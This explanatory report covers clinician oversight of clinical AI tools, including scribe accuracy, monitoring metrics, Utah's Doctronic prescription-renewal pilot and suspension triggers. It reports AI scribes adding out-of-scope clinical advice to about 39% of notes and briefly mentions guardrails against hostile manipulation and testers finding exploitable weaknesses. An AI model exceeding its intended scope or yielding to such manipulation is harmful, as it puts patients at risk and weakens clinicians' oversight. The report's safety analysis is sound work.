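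This conclusion rests largely on what experts said in workshops, not on measurements of clinicians over time. One product they discussed, the AI scribe TORTUS, achieved a precision of 0.989 in real use. Precision usually means the share of a system's output that is correct. If it refers here to individual statements, about one statement in 90 is wrong, and a note with 20 statements has about a 20% chance of containing at least one error. A doctor who checked all 100 statements in five such notes would find about one error, so her attention might fade.

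Some of the experts wanted fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians acknowledged they could not guarantee that accuracy in their own transcription. The experts proposed a measure that combines how often errors occur with how serious they are, since a missing allergy matters more than a misspelled street name.

The TORTUS study tested two safety mechanisms, first in a virtual environment and then in real-world conditions. The Shell, which removes invented content, worked in both settings. The Context Guardrail protects against users who try to manipulate the model with hostile instructions. It significantly reduced out-of-scope content in the virtual tests but not in real use, because users there weren't trying to manipulate the tool.

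About 39% of real notes produced without active guardrails showed signs of content outside the product's intended purpose, such as a scribe offering clinical advice, compared with 20% of those produced with guardrails. The Context Guardrail probably explains little of that drop, because it had no effect in real use. Not all of this content would affect care, but a doctor who accepts one of these notes may be accepting a clinical suggestion from a product that nobody assessed for making them.

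The MHRA said it would publish detailed case studies of all seven products separately. A hospital considering TORTUS should ask for the product's case study and check how many notes it covered and what counted as an error.

### What the logs can show

The workshops also considered review time and edit depth as indirect signs of how carefully clinicians check. These and three other measures can come from a tool's logs, although each can mislead:

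| Measure | What a change might mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | A rise could mean better outputs or less checking | It doesn't show whether the accepted outputs were right |
| Review time | A fall could mean that doctors are skimming | The timer may include a phone call, or miss reading done before it started |
| Edit depth, the share of words changed | A fall could mean better drafts or less effort | Adding the word "no" can matter more than rewriting a paragraph |
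| Overrides later shown right or wrong | More right overrides could mean better judgement | Wrong outputs that doctors accepted are not counted |
| Non-use | A rise could mean distrust, a poor fit or a busy ward | The EHR may not record ignored outputs |

Overrides are the most informative of these, but a hospital has to look at the number of correct overrides as well as the percentage. Suppose doctors override 100 suggestions in one quarter, and a later review finds that 70 of those overrides were right. In the next quarter they override 40, and 36 were right. If the tool hasn't improved, doctors now catch about half as many wrong suggestions as before, perhaps because they notice only the obvious ones. A hospital that looked only at the percentage could mistake this for better judgement, because the share of correct overrides rose from 70% to 90%.

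The hospital should also break the figures down by shift, ward and patient group. It should be careful about using them to judge individual doctors, because a doctor who knows that her manager looks for short review times can leave a draft open without reading it to make her review seem longer.

### When acceptance rises and review gets faster

Suppose doctors accept 94% of an AI scribe's draft notes unchanged in January and 98% in June, while the median time between opening a draft and accepting it falls to 9 seconds. A typical draft has 200 words, which takes 50 seconds to read at 240 words a minute.

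Doctors may be checking less, or the tool may have improved. The table shows how either one can produce the same acceptance rate, assuming that doctors change a draft only when it contains an important error.

| Per 1,000 drafts | Drafts with an important error | Errors doctors correct | Errors left in the record | Accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80 | 60 | 20 | 94% |
| June, if the tool improved | 27 | 20 | 7 | 98% |
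| June, if doctors check less | 80 | 20 | 60 | 98% |

The hospital's log contains only the last column, so the hospital cannot tell from it whether the number of errors left in the record has fallen by about two thirds since January or tripled.

The review times don't show whether the tool has improved or doctors are checking less. At least half of the reviews were too short for the doctor to read the whole note after opening it. But a doctor who has just seen the patient may need to check only the drugs, the allergies and the plan, or may have read the draft as it appeared during the consultation. It's also possible that doctors are checking less because the tool has improved.

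A blinded re-check of a random sample can tell the explanations apart:

1. Draw 300 drafts from January and 300 from June, including drafts that doctors edited or rejected.
2. Remove the dates, the doctors' names and any sign of what the doctors changed, and mix the two sets.
3. Ask clinicians who were not involved to compare each original draft with the consultation recording and the patient's chart, using one written definition of an important error.
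4. Then use the log to find out which of those errors the doctors had corrected.

In January's sample, the reviewers would find about 24 drafts with an important error. If the tool has improved, they would find about 8 in June's sample. The plausible ranges for the true error rates, 5.4% to 11.6% in January and 1.4% to 5.2% in June, do not overlap. If doctors are instead checking less, the reviewers would find about 24 again in June, but doctors would have corrected only about 6 of them, compared with 18 in January.

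When the tool makes fewer errors, it is harder to measure how often doctors catch them. If only 8 drafts in June were wrong and doctors corrected 6 of them, that result would be consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from 41% to 93%. The hospital would then need a larger sample, or a simulation with deliberately inserted errors.

At five minutes per draft, the re-check takes 50 hours. It also requires the original drafts and the recordings, and the hospital should decide before launch how long to keep them because recordings raise privacy questions. For the antibiotic tool, the reviewers would need the scanned letters as well as the fields the tool reads, or they would miss the same penicillin allergy that the tool and the doctor missed.

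It is unclear how many hospitals monitor the setting in use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, none of which reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. Yesil takes this to mean that oversight vanishes once the software goes live. The paper does not name the review, so its methods are hard to check. The studies may also have left out mechanisms that the hospitals had, particularly if the researchers were writing about how they built the model. The finding is a reason to ask a hospital for its monitoring plan, but it is not evidence that hospitals generally lack one.

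### Asking clinicians to confirm less

Monitoring may also show that a setting is stricter than necessary. One way to loosen it is through a **predetermined change control plan**, in which the manufacturer and the body that assesses its device agree in advance which changes the manufacturer may make later and what evidence each one needs.

An AI Airlock workshop considered such a plan for DeepX AI, a tool that triages skin lesions for possible cancer. Participants discussed whether the plan could allow clinicians to confirm fewer of the tool's outputs in stages, but they did not test this with patients. The MHRA concluded that removing a confirmation step can change a device's risks, and possibly its legal class, even if the model stays the same. A manufacturer that judges changes by how much code they affect could wrongly treat removing the step as minor.

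NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool, which drafts hospital discharge summaries, has a more detailed plan for changes to its prompts, reference data, underlying model and monitoring. Each type of change has its own triggers, required evidence and human sign-off. The team continuously monitors measures such as the rate of invented content, and a planned change cannot go ahead if the tool misses its thresholds. A hospital could apply the same rule to a change of setting, with the doctors' catch rate as one of the measures.

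Draft UK regulations published in 2026 include these plans, but only for devices that an approved body assesses. They therefore exclude Class I devices.

### Delegating some cases completely

Another approach is to let the AI handle some cases alone and keep the clinician fully involved in the rest. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose sending each case down one of three paths: AI only, clinician only, or clinician and AI together. They argue that there is little evidence that keeping a human in every decision improves results, that doing so takes time from overstretched staff, and that the AI's answer can bias the clinician who reviews it.

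Their example is COBIx, a tool that examines images of bowel biopsies. These make up about 10% of a laboratory's tissue samples, and 30% to 40% of them are normal. COBIx sorts them into one normal and four abnormal categories. Under the proposal:

- A pathologist alone handles images that are out of focus or show the wrong tissue, and cases where the patient's history makes a "normal" result unreliable.
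- The AI alone reports biopsies that it confidently classifies as normal.
- A pathologist reviews abnormal findings together with the AI's output, even when the AI is confident, because a mistake about a possible cancer matters more.

AI models often give high confidence scores to wrong answers, so the score alone is not enough to choose the path. Jia and colleagues also consider the type of task, the patient's history, the importance of the decision, and the errors the AI and humans are each known to make. They think the approach suits image analysis better than intensive care, where a patient's condition can change quickly.

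In the paper described earlier, three of the researchers, Lawton, Porter and Habli, advised hospitals to use only tools that provide information. The two positions are more compatible than they look, because both avoid having a clinician approve an answer that she had little part in reaching.

The greatest risk is a cancer that the AI classifies as normal with high confidence, because no pathologist would see that biopsy. Regular checks of a random sample would find frequent errors of this kind but could easily miss rare ones. The proposal is a framework, so it doesn't show how many cancers COBIx would miss if it reported biopsies without a pathologist.

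### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has a plan to loosen a human control setting in stages with real patients. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions, and the service opened in January 2026.

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks a dispensing database, asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health, and then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*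 (2026) sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Equivalent setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Required acceptance |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Act unless stopped |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Act unless stopped |

In every phase, patients can ask for a physician, and pharmacists can refer a renewal to one. The agreement lists measures to track, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before Phase 2 begins. Without a numerical threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether Doctronic has met that standard.

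The department was replying to the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately, arguing that every refill needs clinical reassessment. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a reasonable answer for Phase 1, but it doesn't address whether the software should later act before a physician reviews the renewal.

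After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where physicians and the AI disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

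Even if all 250 patients in Phase 1 avoided serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 1.2% (3 divided by 250). That rate would also be for the AI and the physicians together, because the physicians could stop the AI's mistakes before they reached a pharmacy.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months, which the state published in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. If they saw the recommendation before deciding, automation bias could have raised the agreement rate.

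A higher figure of 97% comes from counting a recommendation as right if at least one of two physicians agreed with it, according to commentary quoted by Human Progress. Reviewers found that 31% of the AI's referrals to physicians were overcautious.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement. But two physicians who lack a recent blood result can agree with each other and with the AI, and all three can be wrong. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

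The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended several restrictions for specific drugs in May while leaving the pilot running. It proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list of about 190 eligible medicines. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, it proposed requiring current laboratory results, regular physician visits, and questions about bleeding before every refill, with any "yes" going to a physician.

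The memo argues that patients' full health records matter less here because the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it also calls for laboratory results for several drugs on the list, which suggests the original list was too broad.

The pilot was still in Phase 1 when Fierce Healthcare described the May results. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed it among the state's pilots on 9 October. The agreement's first 12 months ended later that month, and it allows one extension of up to a year. Anyone citing the pilot as a precedent would need to check whether the state granted that extension and whether the pilot ever left Phase 1. If it stayed in Phase 1, it has tested only required acceptance, not any looser setting.

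Utah has approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Nolla Health's AI may write first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). State and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene (Associated Press, 2026, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*).

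### Should software act before anyone approves?

The case for "act unless stopped" is strongest when waiting harms patients and the human check adds little. Utah's memo cites estimates that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed, and that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Faster renewals could prevent only the fraction of those deaths caused by expired prescriptions. The memo also notes that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny, as when a covering clinician works through a queue of requests. Most states already let pharmacists give emergency refills based on dispensing history alone.

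Software that asks every patient about side effects and new drugs may check more thoroughly than a physician giving a hurried approval. It would also leave physicians more time for the patients it refers to them. In that case, requiring a physician's approval could delay treatment without making it safer.

The strongest case against it concerns errors that are rare, serious and hard to see. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that emergency doctors and pharmacists can talk to patients face to face, while Doctronic's AI relies on a text conversation. It also accepts that missing records matter most for long-term illnesses, which are what the pilot covers. The American College of Physicians, a professional society, adds that a refill request can be a chance to discover that a patient's condition is getting worse. A patient who doesn't recognise a symptom may not report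 it to the software.

Checking a sample of renewals afterwards gives limited protection. Suppose 5 of 1,000 renewals in a month are seriously wrong. A random 5% sample has about a 23% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about 41%. Software can also repeat the same mistake for every similar patient before anyone notices, whereas a careless doctor affects only her own patients.

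The case for letting the software act before a physician reviews its decision is stronger for some renewals than for others. If the software wrongly renews a hay fever tablet, a physician who reviews the case the next day can phone the patient, probably before any harm occurs. If it wrongly renews apixaban for a patient who is bleeding, review the next day may be too late. Utah's restrictions on particular drugs therefore make more sense than one setting for the whole product. Starting a new antibiotic in hospital is poorly suited to later review, because a nurse may give the first dose before anyone checks the order.

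### When to tighten, suspend or switch off

A hospital should write its triggers down before launch, when nobody has to defend a recent decision. For the antibiotic tool, they might be:

| What happens | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy receives an order that nobody accepted | Switch the tool off | Any doctor or pharmacist on duty |
| A wrong suggestion causes serious harm or nearly does | Switch it off until someone has investigated | Any doctor or pharmacist on duty |
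| The allergy data stop arriving, or the model changes without notice | Suspend suggestions until the test scripts pass | The on-call IT lead |
| A re-check finds that doctors catch fewer than 60% of wrong suggestions | Tighten, for example by adding a compulsory question | The clinical safety officer |
| The tool is wrong more often for one group of patients | Stop suggestions for that group | The clinical safety officer |
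| Error and catch rates stay within their limits for a year | Consider a looser setting | A committee that includes ward doctors, nurses and pharmacists |

One way to tighten the setting is to remove a drug from the tool's list, as Utah proposed for flecainide. This can reduce the risk without interrupting anyone with another click, which tired doctors may soon press without reading. If a hospital switches from pre-selection to required acceptance, it should watch for unanswered drafts.

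Triggers based on small samples will produce false alarms. Suppose a hospital checks 50 suggestions a week from a tool that is wrong 4% of the time. It will find an average of two errors a week. If the hospital suspends the tool whenever it finds five or more, chance alone will cause a suspension two or three times a year. Combining four weeks of results would reduce the false alarms, but a single error that could have killed someone should trigger a response immediately. The MHRA likewise recommends that manufacturers justify their thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds.

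Returning to a stricter setting also takes staff. If Utah reached Phase 3 with 1,000 renewals a month, physicians would review 50 to 100 of them. Going back to Phase 1 would mean reviewing all 1,000, and Doctronic might no longer have enough physicians. Before a hospital loosens a setting, it should identify who would do the extra checking if it had to reverse the change. If nobody is available, its only quick response to a problem is to switch the tool off.

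In Utah, either the Office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time for any reason. The licensing board can only advise. The Office therefore both runs the programme and decides whether it is safe enough to continue, which makes the independent evaluation more important. A hospital faces the same conflict if the executive who bought a tool is the only person who can suspend it.

One person on duty should be able to switch the tool off, but loosening a setting can wait for a committee and a year of evidence. A pharmacist who sees a second strange penicillin order at three in the morning should not have to prove that the tool is at fault before switching it off. If the pharmacist is wrong, doctors choose antibiotics themselves for the rest of the night.
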